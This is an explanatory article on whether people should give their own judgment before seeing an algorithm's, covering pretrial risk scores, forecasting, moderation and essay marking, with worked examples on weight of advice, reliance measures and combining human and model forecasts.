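# Asking for the human judgment before showing the algorithm's: forecasting, pretrial risk scores, content moderation and essay scoring

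## What it means to ask for the human judgment first

In many kinds of work, a person and an algorithm now judge the same case. A forecaster has a statistical forecast as well as her own. A content moderator has a classifier's verdict on the post he is reading, and an essay marker may have a mark from a scoring engine. In many American courts, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial has a risk score, a statistical estimate of the chance that the defendant will miss court or be rearrested. The person usually makes the final decision. Green and Chen point out in *Disparate Interactions* that risk assessments inform judges, who then decide.

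The designer of such a workflow has to decide whether people see the algorithm's answer before committing to their own. The choice is hard because people who see the algorithm's answer first may move towards it even when it is wrong, while people who commit first may keep their own answer even when the algorithm's is better.

### One defendant, three orders

Suppose that a court's tool puts the chance that a certain defendant will miss court or be rearrested at 60 per cent, and that the judge, reading the same file without the tool, would put it at 40. (A real judge need not write down a percentage at all, but numbers make the differences easy to follow.)

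In a human-first workflow, the judge reads the file and records an estimate of, say, 40, then sees the algorithm's score of 60 and records a final answer of 46. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system, where "judge" means anyone who takes advice and then decides. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports an online experiment that used this sequence. In one task, participants predicted whether a defendant from Broward County, Florida, would reoffend within two years. They read a profile of eight features, such as age, earlier offences and the current charge, then recorded a yes-or-no prediction and their confidence in it. They then saw predictions from one or more models, each right 70 per cent of the time, with a short explanation, and recorded a final prediction.

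In an algorithm-first workflow, the judge sees the algorithm's risk score before she reads the rest of the file. She sees a score of 60, reads the charge and the history with that number in mind, and writes 50. She would have written 40 if she hadn't seen the score, but there is no record of that.

With a blind second judgment, the judge records 40 and never sees the score. A fixed rule then combines the two numbers. If the rule is a plain average, the result is 50, the same as in the algorithm-first run, but here anyone can see which part came from the judge and which from the tool.

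A rule can also compare the two judgments without averaging them. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) study one such rule, which they call the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI system independently answer yes or no. If they agree, that answer stands. Otherwise, a second person decides. If the court treats any score above 50 as high risk, the judge's 40 and the tool's 60 fall on opposite sides, so a second judge, who hasn't seen the tool's score either, decides.

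Researchers use several names for the same distinction. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) contrasts "AI-first" workflows with "human-first" ones, in which the person makes a provisional decision before seeing any recommendation. *Who Goes First?* (2022), an experiment in medical imaging, calls the two arrangements "one-step" and "two-step". Reviews of the field often use "concurrent" and "sequential".

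### What a first judgment is for

An organisation that collects a first judgment can use it in three ways, and a workflow that suits one may be useless for another.

The most common approach is to let the person revise the first judgment. The 40 is then provisional, and its purpose is to make the judge think about the file before seeing the score. The judge need not see the score in every case. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), participants predicted the risk of 50 defendants in steps of 10 percentage points, and a policy determined for each defendant whether to show participants the algorithm's estimate afterwards.

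In mechanical combination, a formula combines the first judgment with the algorithm's output, and no human revises the result. The simplest formula is an average, which turns a judge's estimate of 40 and a tool's estimate of 60 into 50. A formula that gives the tool twice the judge's weight yields about 53. The judge doesn't have to decide how much to trust the tool, because whoever chose the formula has already decided that for every case.

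Or the first judgment can serve as a check on the algorithm. The court might send every defendant on whom judge and tool differ by more than 30 points to a second reader, or it might change no decision at all and simply collect the gaps, to find out whether the tool runs high for one kind of charge. A check of this sort works only if the person's answer owes nothing to the algorithm's. A judge who has already seen the 60 will tend to confirm it, and her agreement then tells the court very little. (Even an independent check is weak where person and algorithm make the same mistakes, a matter of error correlation.)

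These uses do not exclude one another. Once the judge's 40 is on file, the court can let the judge revise it today and still calculate next year what an average would have given. It could not do this with an estimate the judge had formed after seeing the score. Berger and colleagues built their comparison similarly, without a live trial of the confirmation tree, by pairing up judgments from ten existing datasets that people had made without AI help.

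A recorded first answer is not automatically independent, though. Someone who knows that the algorithm's answer is coming may put little effort into her own. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, guarded against this in an experiment in which workers sorted blurred images into 16 categories. Once the AI recommendation appeared, workers could keep their first choice or switch to the recommendation, but could not pick a third category, so a careless first choice could leave them with two wrong options. The effect of repeated exposure to the AI is harder to prevent. In an online study where 46 people sorted fictitious patients into three diseases, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, noticed that repeated contact with the AI could influence the estimates people gave before they saw its advice. Similarly, a judge's first answer on her five-hundredth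 case may be influenced by the 499 scores she has already seen.

### Measuring movement: weight of advice and anchoring

Weight of advice is the share of the distance from the first answer to the advice that a person moves:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

The judge who started at 40, saw a score of 60 and ended at 46 moved 6 of the 20 points between her first estimate and the score, so her weight of advice is 0.3. It would be 0 if she had ignored the score, 0.5 if she had moved halfway to it, and 1 if she had adopted it.

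The ratio can be undefined or fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If the judge's first answer is also 60, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. If her first answer is 58 and she ends on 64, the weight is 3, although she moved only 6 points. If she reacts against the score and goes from 40 down to 36, the weight is −0.2. Researchers therefore clean the data, and the cleaning affects the result. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports two summaries. One drops every case in which the first answer and the advice are less than five units apart, clips the remaining ratios to the range from 0 to 1, and averages them within each participant and then across participants. The other uses least squares to find the single weight w, between 0 and 1, for which w × (advice − first) best fits all the observed movements. Before the limits on w apply, this weight is an average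 of the case-by-case weights in which each case counts in proportion to the square of the gap between the first answer and the advice.

Averaging the weights and fitting them by least squares can give very different results. If the judge whose weight was 0.3 has a second case in which she starts at 50, sees 52 and moves to 52, her weight in that case is 1. The plain average of the two is 0.65, but the least-squares weight is (20 × 6 + 2 × 2) / (20² + 2²), or about 0.31, because least squares counts the 20-point gap far more than the two-point gap. It also helps to check whether a study has inverted the fraction. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, inverts it in its appendix, which would turn the judge's 0.3 into 3.3.

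The right weight for the tool's advice depends on how accurate the tool is compared with the judge. A weight of 0.3 is too low if the tool is much more accurate and too high if it is much less accurate. Egocentric discounting is when judges give advice less weight than its accuracy warrants because they favour their own answers.

Anchoring happens when a value a person has already seen pulls her judgment towards it. A judge who would have said 40 but writes 50 after seeing a score of 60 at the top of the file has anchored on the score. *Who Goes First?* found a higher risk of anchoring when the AI's output was shown from the start. Weight of advice also describes movement towards the algorithm, but the ratio can be calculated only if the person gives her own judgment first. This movement is not always an error, since a pull towards a good estimate improves the final answer.

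### Measuring mistakes: over-reliance, under-reliance and the Brier score

Over-reliance is following the algorithm when it is wrong, as when a judge accepts a tool's high-risk flag for a defendant who would have come to court and not been rearrested. Under-reliance is rejecting the algorithm when it is right, as when a judge overrides the flag and the police rearrest the defendant a month later.

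Both happen in the same groups of people. Across the ten datasets of Berger and colleagues, which include predictions of rearrest, people who disagreed with a correct AI answer adopted it only 34 per cent of the time. When the AI's contrary answer was wrong, they kept their own correct one 80 per cent of the time. Such stubbornness does more harm when the algorithm is usually right, as it was in 77 per cent of these cases. The independent tiebreakers in the confirmation tree sided with a correct AI more often, 71 per cent of the time, but rejected an incorrect one only 47 per cent of the time.

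*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) raises a serious objection to counting errors this way. It describes a task in which the person has been right 60 per cent of the time and the AI 99.999 per cent. Following the AI on the one occasion in a hundred thousand when it fails would count as over-reliance, though any sensible person would have followed it. The paper calls this way of counting outcome-graded and proposes a strategy-graded alternative, under which reliance is appropriate if the AI was *expected* to do better than the person.

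Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, make a related criticism of how researchers measure reliance. If a person with an AI does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, she seems to rely on it too little. Yet researchers who count outcomes in such experiments often report over-reliance, because they trace most of the loss to wrong recommendations that people accepted. Guo and colleagues instead define reliance as the probability that the person goes with the AI's answer when it differs from her own. They compare this probability with that of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and draws the right conclusions from it. This lets them split the loss into two parts, one from following the AI too often or too rarely overall and the other from following it on the wrong cases. The two parts need different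 remedies. Telling judges how accurate the tool has been might correct how often they follow it, but it will not help them spot the defendants it is wrong about.

The outcome-graded definitions remain the usual ones, and they are adequate for reporting what happened. They are weak evidence that a person acted unreasonably.

The standard measure of accuracy for probability forecasts is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, coded 0 or 1. Lower is better. If the defendant is rearrested, the judge's first answer of 40 per cent scores (0.40 − 1)² = 0.36, her revised 46 per cent scores 0.29, and the tool's 60 per cent scores 0.16. If he is not, the three scores are 0.16, 0.21 and 0.36, and the revision made her score worse. Because the ranking depends on the outcome, one defendant is not enough to show which forecasts are better, and the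 comparison should use the mean score over many cases. Someone who answers 50 per cent every time scores exactly 0.25, which is a useful baseline for judging whether a forecaster knows anything.

### The order decides what anyone can find out

When a judge in an algorithm-first court accepts the tool's "high risk" rating, she may have thought so anyway or she may have deferred, and the file is identical in both cases. Almog gives this ambiguity as the reason for showing the recommendation only after an initial choice. Guo and colleagues account for it by defining reliance only for cases where the person's and the algorithm's answers differ. Human-first data have the same limitation when the first answer matches the advice, but the reader at least knows that the person reached that answer alone, and every disagreement is informative.

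In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people made a decision before seeing the advice and could then revise it. They also show that the number of errors counted as over-reliance depends on whether researchers record this first answer. If a person is wrong at first, receives wrong advice and stays wrong, one common definition counts this as over-reliance because the final answer matches the wrong advice. A newer definition excludes the case because the advice didn't change the answer. Without a first answer, researchers can apply only the broader definition, so they will attribute to the algorithm some errors that people would have made without it.

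Researchers can still measure the average effect of an algorithm-first workflow. If a court randomly assigns defendants to judges who see the score or judges who don't, and the judges' estimates average 50 in one group and 40 in the other, the score changed the estimates by 10 points on average. This is good evidence about the policy, but a defence lawyer can't use it to determine whether the score influenced the judge in her client's case.

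However, keeping the first answer also lets others see when people defer to the algorithm, and people behave differently when they are watched. In Almog's experiment with 450 freelance workers, some knew that an evaluator would see how often they switched to the AI's recommendation. They switched in 26.2 per cent of cases, compared with 30.5 per cent among workers whose switching stayed private, and were less accurate (76.4 per cent against 79.1 per cent). The evaluator's instructions were to judge only expected accuracy.

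### Four kinds of decision-maker

Forecasters, judges, moderators and essay markers can all give their judgment before or after seeing the algorithm's. They differ in whether anyone ever learns the right answer and in what effect their judgment has.

| | What shows who was right | When | Decides or predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | The event, or the sales figure | Days to years later | Predicts; others usually act on it |
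| Judge | The defendant's conduct, if released | Weeks or months later; never if detained | Decides |
| Content moderator | No outside event; a further reading of the rules | On appeal or audit, if at all | Decides |
| Essay marker | No outside event; marks from other trained markers | When someone marks the essay again | Decides the mark, alone or with others |

The Brier score suits forecasting best, because the outcome eventually becomes known and can be scored 0 or 1. In pretrial decisions, whether a defendant would miss court can be observed only if he is released. Nobody can tell whether a tool was right to rate a detained defendant high risk, and a court that detains most high scorers will rarely discover that the tool rated someone too high. In content moderation and essay scoring, an algorithm is considered wrong when it differs from a reference judgment, usually an expert's or a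 panel's. If the experts saw the algorithm's answer before giving theirs, the reference judgment may itself be anchored to that answer.

The last column matters as much. A forecaster who doesn't use a better forecast simply makes a worse prediction. A judge may accept that the risk is 60 per cent and still release the defendant, because he would lose his job if detained or because the likely offence is minor. Such an override isn't evidence that she relies too little on the tool, since the tool estimates risk and she decides whether to release. Experiments on risk scores often remove this difference by asking only for a prediction, as Tsuchiya and Baba did, and 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review relied on lay people or crowd workers. Evidence from practising judges was slow to appear. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), which develops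 methods for testing a risk score in the field, notes that earlier estimates of the effect on judges' decisions came from observational data or from hypothetical cases in surveys.

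## When a human judgment adds something to a better algorithm

A formula that combines a person's answer with an algorithm's can be more accurate than the algorithm alone, even if the person is less accurate than the algorithm, as long as their mistakes differ enough. So a first judgment may be worth a judge's or an essay marker's time even when the organisation already has a better algorithm.

### The record in the algorithm's favour

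The psychologist Paul Meehl began the modern comparison with his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He gathered about twenty studies in which clinicians and a statistical rule had predicted the same outcomes, such as success in training or return to prison. In nearly all of them, the rule did at least as well as the clinicians.

In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), Grove and Meehl distinguish two methods of combining information. In the clinical method a person combines it informally, sometimes after discussing the case with colleagues, and in the mechanical method a formula does. Both methods can use the same data, which may include an interviewer's ratings, so a formula that beats clinicians can still depend on human judgment for its inputs. Robyn Dawes made this point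 in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). He found that even crude formulas, with equal weights on a few sensible predictors, often did better than experts, and concluded that people are good at choosing predictors but bad at combining them.

Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found mechanical prediction only about 10 per cent more accurate on average than clinical judgment. It was substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, so in more than half of them the gap was small, absent or reversed. A more recent review, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), still describes statistical models as usually matching or beating experts.

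Such comparisons help an organisation that must choose between human judgment and the algorithm, but they do not show whether combining the two would do better than the algorithm alone.

### How much weight a less accurate person deserves

Suppose that a shop has two forecasts of each week's sales, one from a model and one from the manager, who hasn't seen the model's. Let a be the size of the model's typical error and h the size of the manager's, each measured as the square root of the mean squared error. Let r be the correlation between their errors. It is near 1 if they miss in the same direction and in proportion, 0 if there is no linear relation between their misses, and negative if one tends to be too high when the other is too low. Assume also that neither runs high or low on average. (If the manager always runs five units high, the shop can subtract five.)

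Most combination methods produce a weighted sum of the forecasts, as *Managerial Judgment and Forecast Combination* notes. With a weight of w on the manager and 1 − w on the model, the combined forecast has a mean squared error of

w²h² + (1 − w)²a² + 2w(1 − w)·r·a·h

The last term grows with the overlap between their mistakes. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight that makes the whole expression smallest:

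best human weight = (a² − r·a·h) / (a² + h² − 2·r·a·h)

The denominator is the mean squared difference between the two forecasts, so it is positive unless they always agree. The weight is therefore positive only if the numerator is positive, which requires r to be below a/h.

Take a = 10 and h = 14, so that the manager's errors are 40 per cent larger than the model's and the threshold a/h is about 0.71. If r is 0.3, then r·a·h is 42, and the best weight is (100 − 42) / (100 + 196 − 84), or about 0.27. The combined error is about 9.2, compared with 10 for the model alone. Other correlations give quite different results:

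| Error correlation | Best human weight (not below 0) | Error at that weight | Error of a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34 | 8.1 | 8.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.27 | 9.2 | 9.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 9.7 | 10.4 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 10.0 | 11.4 |

When r is 0.8, the formula gives the manager's forecast a weight of −0.17, which moves the combined forecast away from hers. This can help if she makes the model's mistakes in exaggerated form, because a forecast above the model's then suggests that both are too high, and one below it suggests that both are too low. But the gain would be tiny (an error of 9.9 instead of 10) and would depend on a precise estimate of r, so a sensible designer gives her forecast no weight.

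The formula also works for probabilities, such as the chance that a defendant will be rearrested, even though the court sees only whether it happens. Part of each error is then due to chance, which affects both forecasters equally. This chance error adds the same amount to a², h² and r·a·h, so it cancels out of the fraction.

### Half and half

Few organisations know r before they start, and *Hybrid Intelligence Forecasting*, a review of combined human and machine forecasts, lists how to handle correlation among the field's remaining gaps. Weighting the two forecasts equally avoids having to estimate r. In *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, Blattberg and Hoch (1990) combined simple database models with managers' intuition in five business forecasting situations. The combination always did better than either input alone. On average it raised R², the share of the variation that a forecast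 explains, by 0.09 over the better single input, an improvement of 16 per cent in cross-validated analyses. They then assessed the rule in their subtitle, 50 per cent model and 50 per cent manager.

Under the formula, if the person and the model are equally accurate, the best weight is exactly one half, whatever the correlation between their errors, short of perfect correlation. If the model is better, the average beats it only when h² + 2·r·a·h is less than 3a². In the shop example, the error correlation must be below about 0.37. Blattberg and Hoch's result came from simple models of the 1980s, and an equal split with a much stronger model could easily be less accurate than the model alone.

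*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that combining human and language model forecasts did not help in a tournament on predicting how new ventures would fare. Combining the best human expert with the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave a rank correlation of 0.67 with the actual outcomes, no better than the model alone. No other pairing of a human with a model showed a gain either. In general, adding weaker forecasters to strong ones made the forecasts worse.

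Combining human and algorithmic judgments is also harder when nobody has measured the algorithm's accuracy on the task. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) consider a forecaster who has her own estimate and can add some weight on an AI's. She knows how her estimate relates to the truth and how the two estimates vary together, but not how closely the AI's tracks the truth. They look for a weight that would help her under every possibility she thinks plausible. Such a weight exists if the errors of the two estimates are uncorrelated or negatively correlated and she can count on some minimum positive relation between the AI's estimate and the truth.

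If the errors may be positively correlated, it exists only when

γ < δ × (the share of noise in the variance of her own estimate)

where γ is the largest covariance between the errors that she considers possible, and δ is the smallest covariance between the AI's estimate and the truth. More overlap in mistakes therefore requires a better AI, a noisier human or both, which Byun and Wilder see as a move towards automation. They compared human and language-model errors on forecasting and social-science benchmarks and found them positively correlated. Instructing the model to look for factors that others may have missed reduced the correlation, but did not reliably remove it. (Language models also share errors with one another, so consulting several of them may not help much.)

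### What the combination loses when the person sees the answer first

If the manager sees the model's forecast before she writes hers and moves halfway towards it, her error falls from 14 to about 9.7, so she now looks slightly better than the model. The correlation between her errors and the model's rises from 0.3 to about 0.73. She has learned nothing new about next week's sales, and the improvement comes entirely from mixing the model's forecast into her own.

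This mixing does no harm if the pull is known and constant, because the shop can undo it. In the earlier example, the judge who saw a risk score of 60 wrote 50. If the court knows that she always moves halfway toward the score, it can recover her own estimate as (50 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5 = 40. The shop can skip this step and instead raise the manager's weight from 0.27 to 0.55, which gives a combined error of 9.2, as before.

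The pull becomes a problem when its size is unknown or varies from case to case. A judge who writes 50 after seeing 60 may have begun at 40 and moved halfway, at 45 and moved a third of the way, or at 20 and moved three-quarters. If she adopts the score outright, we can't calculate what she would have said without it. Suppose the manager copies the model in half of all weeks and ignores it in the other half, regardless of which of them is right. The best combination then has an error of 10 in the weeks she copies the model and 9.2 in the weeks she ignores it, or 9.6 overall. Measured in squared error, half the benefit of asking her is lost.

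To estimate how much an algorithm pulls people's judgments towards its own, an organisation has to let some people answer without the algorithm or vary what it shows them. Lee and Alvero (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, took the second approach in selective college admissions. They randomly varied which of two similarly accurate models produced the score that officers saw with each application. The choice of model had little effect on the officers' decisions, so a correction based on people who follow scores closely would have distorted these officers' judgments.

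Some formulas for merging human and machine predictions are derived by assuming that the two are independent. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) describes one, by Kerrigan and colleagues, that merges a person's prediction with a classifier's using a record of her past predictions and the correct answers. The assumption is doubtful when both predictions are based on the same file, and false when she has seen the classifier's prediction before making her own.

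### Private information and the broken leg

A low error correlation often comes from the person knowing something that the algorithm doesn't. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a small model. An outcome is the sum of two quantities, X and U, plus noise. The algorithm has data only on X and uses it perfectly. The expert observes both but notes only whether each is positive or negative, and her judgment adds some noise. The algorithm is much more accurate for many natural distributions, but her answer still reflects the sign of U, which no algorithm trained on X can supply. In a bail hearing, X might be the defendant's record and U something his sister tells the judge about driving him to court.

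A skilled source can therefore add little to a decision. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the marginal value of a source as what it adds to the information a decision-maker already has. An AI that gets better at reading what an expert already reads may help her very little. Likewise, a judge who only rereads the defendant's record carefully may add very little to a risk score based on that record. Some experimental evidence supports designing around this idea. In a crowdsourced experiment, *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) found larger gains over people working alone when the AI had more of the information that people lacked.

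The best-known example of private information is Meehl's. A formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that the professor has just broken his leg. The observer should overrule the formula, because the broken leg will keep him at home and broken legs are too rare for the formula to include.

Fixed weights handle such cases badly. If the observer's estimate is 0 and has a weight of 0.27, the combined estimate is still 66 per cent. A workflow with a formula therefore needs a separate way to report a decisive fact, but people may use it too often. The broken leg and its effect on the evening are both certain, whereas a defendant's nervous manner may mean nothing. Dawes, Faust and Meehl argued in 1989 that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions.

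Economic forecasters seem to have done better with that freedom. *Man vs. Model?* (1990), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, compared macroeconomic models' mechanical forecasts with versions that people had adjusted. The adjustments improved accuracy more often than not, though there were significant exceptions.

### Testing for knowledge that the algorithm lacks

Alur, Laine and colleagues devised a test for whether human judges have information the algorithm lacks, which comparing accuracy cannot show when the humans are less accurate. The analyst pairs cases that are identical in everything the algorithm uses, tosses a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap the two human decisions, and counts the errors in the resulting dataset. She repeats this many times and compares the error counts with that of the real decisions. If people use only the algorithm's information,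 plus noise, swapping should make no systematic difference. If the real decisions have fewer errors than nearly all the shuffled versions, people have used other information.

They tried the test on 3,617 patients who had come to emergency departments with gastrointestinal bleeding. A standard risk score uses nine characteristics of such patients. The doctors' decisions to admit a patient or send him home were right 55 per cent of the time, while a rule that admitted everyone with a score above 7 was right 79 per cent of the time. (The doctors were being cautious. They admitted 99 per cent of the patients who turned out to need it, and the rule admitted only 73 per cent.)

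Among 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on the nine characteristics, there were 44 in which the doctors admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two needed the hospital. The doctors admitted the right patient in 42 of those pairs. This is very strong evidence that they knew something the nine characteristics didn't capture. It is weaker evidence of how much they knew, because swapping their decisions would not have changed the number of errors in the other 956 pairs.

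The test assumes that the decision doesn't affect the outcome. This is false for bail decisions, because a detained defendant can't miss court, so measuring the value of judges' overrides requires other methods. It is also false for college advising, which is meant to change what students do. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapted the test to an advising programme at Georgia State University in which software flagged at-risk students. After cleaning, the data covered 424 students, 3,507 meetings and 20 kinds of intervention, such as recommending a schedule or referring a student to career counselling. Five kinds passed the test, and they accounted for 5,615 of the 8,385 interventions, about two-thirds.

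Schechtman and colleagues call this a necessary but not a sufficient sign of expertise. For instance, a student who asks for help with next term's schedule probably plans to come back whatever the adviser recommends. The evidence is also weaker than the evidence from the hospital in other ways. After correction for multiple tests, the five p-values all lay between 0.039 and 0.050. The researchers also matched students on what the university knew when they enrolled, so an adviser who merely reacted to last term's grades could pass the test, even though an algorithm could use those grades too. But the advisers' notes mention money troubles, career plans and personal circumstances, which an algorithm working from administrative records would miss.

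An organisation that finds private information still has to decide where to use it. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, propose sorting cases into groups within which no model from a chosen class can usefully predict the outcome. Within each group, a simple regression then turns the human judgment into a prediction. In effect, the human judgment gets a separate weight in each group, which is zero where it adds nothing. Alur et al. prove that in every group the regression's squared error is lower than that of any model in the class by at least four times the squared covariance between the human judgment and the outcome, minus a small allowance for imperfect grouping.

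In one of their tests, people looked at photos of groups and guessed which had got out of an escape room. The algorithms worked from 33 features of each photo, including the number of people and their ages. The benchmark model was right 72.2 per cent of the time and the best set of human judges 67.3 per cent. But within every set of photos that the model scored similarly, the human guesses were still related to the outcome. This shows that the guesses contained information that small decision trees using those 33 features did not capture. A model that works from the whole image might capture it.

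### When people do the combining

A well-chosen fixed weighting of the human's and the algorithm's judgments cannot, on average, do worse than the better of the two, because the designer can always give the other a weight of zero. This guarantee doesn't hold when a person sees both answers and makes the final decision.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with an AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, a difference measured in standard deviations), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when the human was better alone (g = 0.46), but fell short of the AI when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving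 the AI's input. The losses therefore reflect how people used the two answers. Asking people for their judgment without showing them the AI's, then combining the two by a fixed rule, might have done better on the same tasks.

In one of these experiments, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone 55 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. In the same experiment, the AI was also right 73 per cent of the time at classifying birds, but people were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

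The hotel reviews also show that a yes-or-no answer from the less accurate judge may add nothing. If the person's and the AI's errors are independent and nothing else is known about a review, the best rule is to follow the AI whenever the two disagree, so the person's answer never changes the decision. If both give probabilities instead, the person's answer can change the decision when the person is confident and the AI is nearly undecided.

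Generative AI has not changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and code experiments, and gathered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with generative AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). The second comparison uses only 171 effect sizes, because few of the experiments tested the AI alone, and the researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but those studies may differ in other ways too, so the researchers treat this as an idea to test in new experiments. The 2024 analysis compared experiments by task, type of AI, explanations and several other features, but not by whether people had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's.

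## What committing first does to the use of advice

Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how people use advice after forming their own answer. The adviser in these experiments was usually another person, but more recent experiments have used the same method with an algorithm as the adviser.

In a judge-advisor experiment, a design that researchers usually credit to Sniezek and Buckley (1995), participants answer the same question before and after seeing advice. In the first experiment in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), 202 people guessed the weight of a person in a photograph and rated, from 0 to 100, the chance that their guess was within 10 pounds of the truth. They all then saw the same advice, 163 pounds, which was the average guess of 415 people in an earlier experiment and was one pound too low. Participants then guessed and rated their confidence again.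 An accurate final guess earned a place in a draw for $10.

The weight of advice then measures how far participants moved towards the 163, but not whether they would have used the advice better if nobody had asked them for a first guess. To find that out, an experimenter has to vary the timing, which the standard design does not do.

### How far people move

A person whose adviser is about as good as she is should move halfway toward the advice, but in the classic experiments people moved much less. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) put the usual mean weight on advice between 0.2 and 0.3, citing Harvey and Fischer (1997) and Soll and Larrick (2009) among others. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, explained such results by egocentric discounting and by the reputations that advisers acquire. On their account, people worry more about bad advice from an average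 adviser than they value the chance of good advice.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 346 results from 129 datasets, with 17,296 participants, and found a higher mean weight of 0.39 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42). People's beliefs about the adviser affected the weight most. It was 0.32 for advisers whom the experimenter described as poor, 0.37 for those described neutrally and 0.48 for those described as good. Age, gender and national culture made no detectable difference. The true mean may be lower, because one test found signs that studies with low weights had gone unpublished. Researchers also usually count a move away from the advice as 0, which raises the average.

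The same mean can result from very different behaviour. Soll and Larrick distinguished people who average the two answers from people who choose one. Suppose a person and her adviser each have a typical error of 10, and their errors are uncorrelated. If she moves 39 per cent of the way towards the advice every time, her error falls to 7.2, barely worse than the 7.1 from an even split. If she adopts the advice outright in 39 per cent of cases and ignores it in the rest, with no idea which answer is closer, her error stays at 10. With an adviser of equal skill, then, most of the harm comes from not combining the answers at all.

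*When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, sorted more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies by whether people declined the advice, adopted it or compromised. Compromise was the most common response overall, but in some studies people declined more often than they compromised. Full adoption was fairly rare.

When the adviser is much better than the person, even a steady compromise loses accuracy. If an algorithm's typical error is 5, the person's is 10, and the errors are again uncorrelated, she should move 80 per cent of the way to the algorithm's estimate, for an error of 4.5. Moving 39 per cent of the way leaves an error of 6.4, worse than the algorithm alone.

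### Why people keep their own answers

Yaniv and Kleinberger favour the explanation that people know the reasons for their own answer but usually cannot see the adviser's. This fits a finding, cited by Bailey and colleagues, that people take more advice when they know little about the subject or find the question hard. It also implies that people will give advice more weight when it comes with reasons, but the evidence for that is mixed. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, together with an AI's answers. When the AI was correct, people who saw only its answer agreed with it 62.5 per cent of the time, while those who also saw its written explanation agreed 89.2 per cent of the time. With visual puzzles, however, explanations did not measurably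 improve accuracy.

Another explanation is that people anchor on their own number. A person who has guessed 145 pounds starts from there and stops adjusting too soon. If this is the main cause, a human-first workflow creates the problem, and the obvious remedy is not to ask for a first answer.

Or, as Logg and colleagues point out, people who ignore an algorithm may trust their own judgment too much and have nothing against algorithms. In that paper's experiments, participants' preference for algorithmic advice was weaker when the alternative was their own estimate than when it was another person's. Confidence clearly plays some part. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale went with about 42 per cent lower odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer. Some of this reluctance may be justified, since people are sometimes confident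 because they are right.

These explanations are compatible, as *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* notes of such mechanisms generally. Discounting advice may also be more reasonable than it looks in a laboratory. Participants would earn more if they took more advice, but *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that outside the laboratory, trusting too easily can turn out very badly for them. This argument is weaker where an organisation has tested an algorithm on its own cases and told its staff the results.

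### Guessing before or after the advice

Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing away from representative advice*, varied the timing of advice in five studies. The Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice* describes two of them, in which people guessed a stranger's age from a photograph. In an online survey of 605 people, half saw the advice before the photograph. The other half saw the photograph, guessed, then saw the advice and could revise their guess. The advice was the median guess of a separate group, but participants believed it came from one other person.

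People who saw sensible advice first gave answers close to it less often than people who had guessed beforehand. Rader and colleagues call this the push-away effect. Those who saw the advice first also trusted it less, judged it more harshly and were more inclined to look for further clues. Someone who reads "41" before seeing the face may treat it as a starting point, look for reasons it might be off, and end on 38 or 45, whereas someone who has already guessed 42 is more likely to take 41 as confirmation and settle on it.

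A later experiment with 1,232 people measured accuracy and included some bad advice, such as an age of 20 or 60 for a man of 40. People who guessed before seeing the advice were more accurate than those who saw it first, whether the advice was good or bad. Those who saw bad advice first stayed too close to it. A habit of adjusting moderately could explain the lower accuracy in both cases, because it moves people away from a good starting number but not far enough from a bad one. Either order was better than having no advice.

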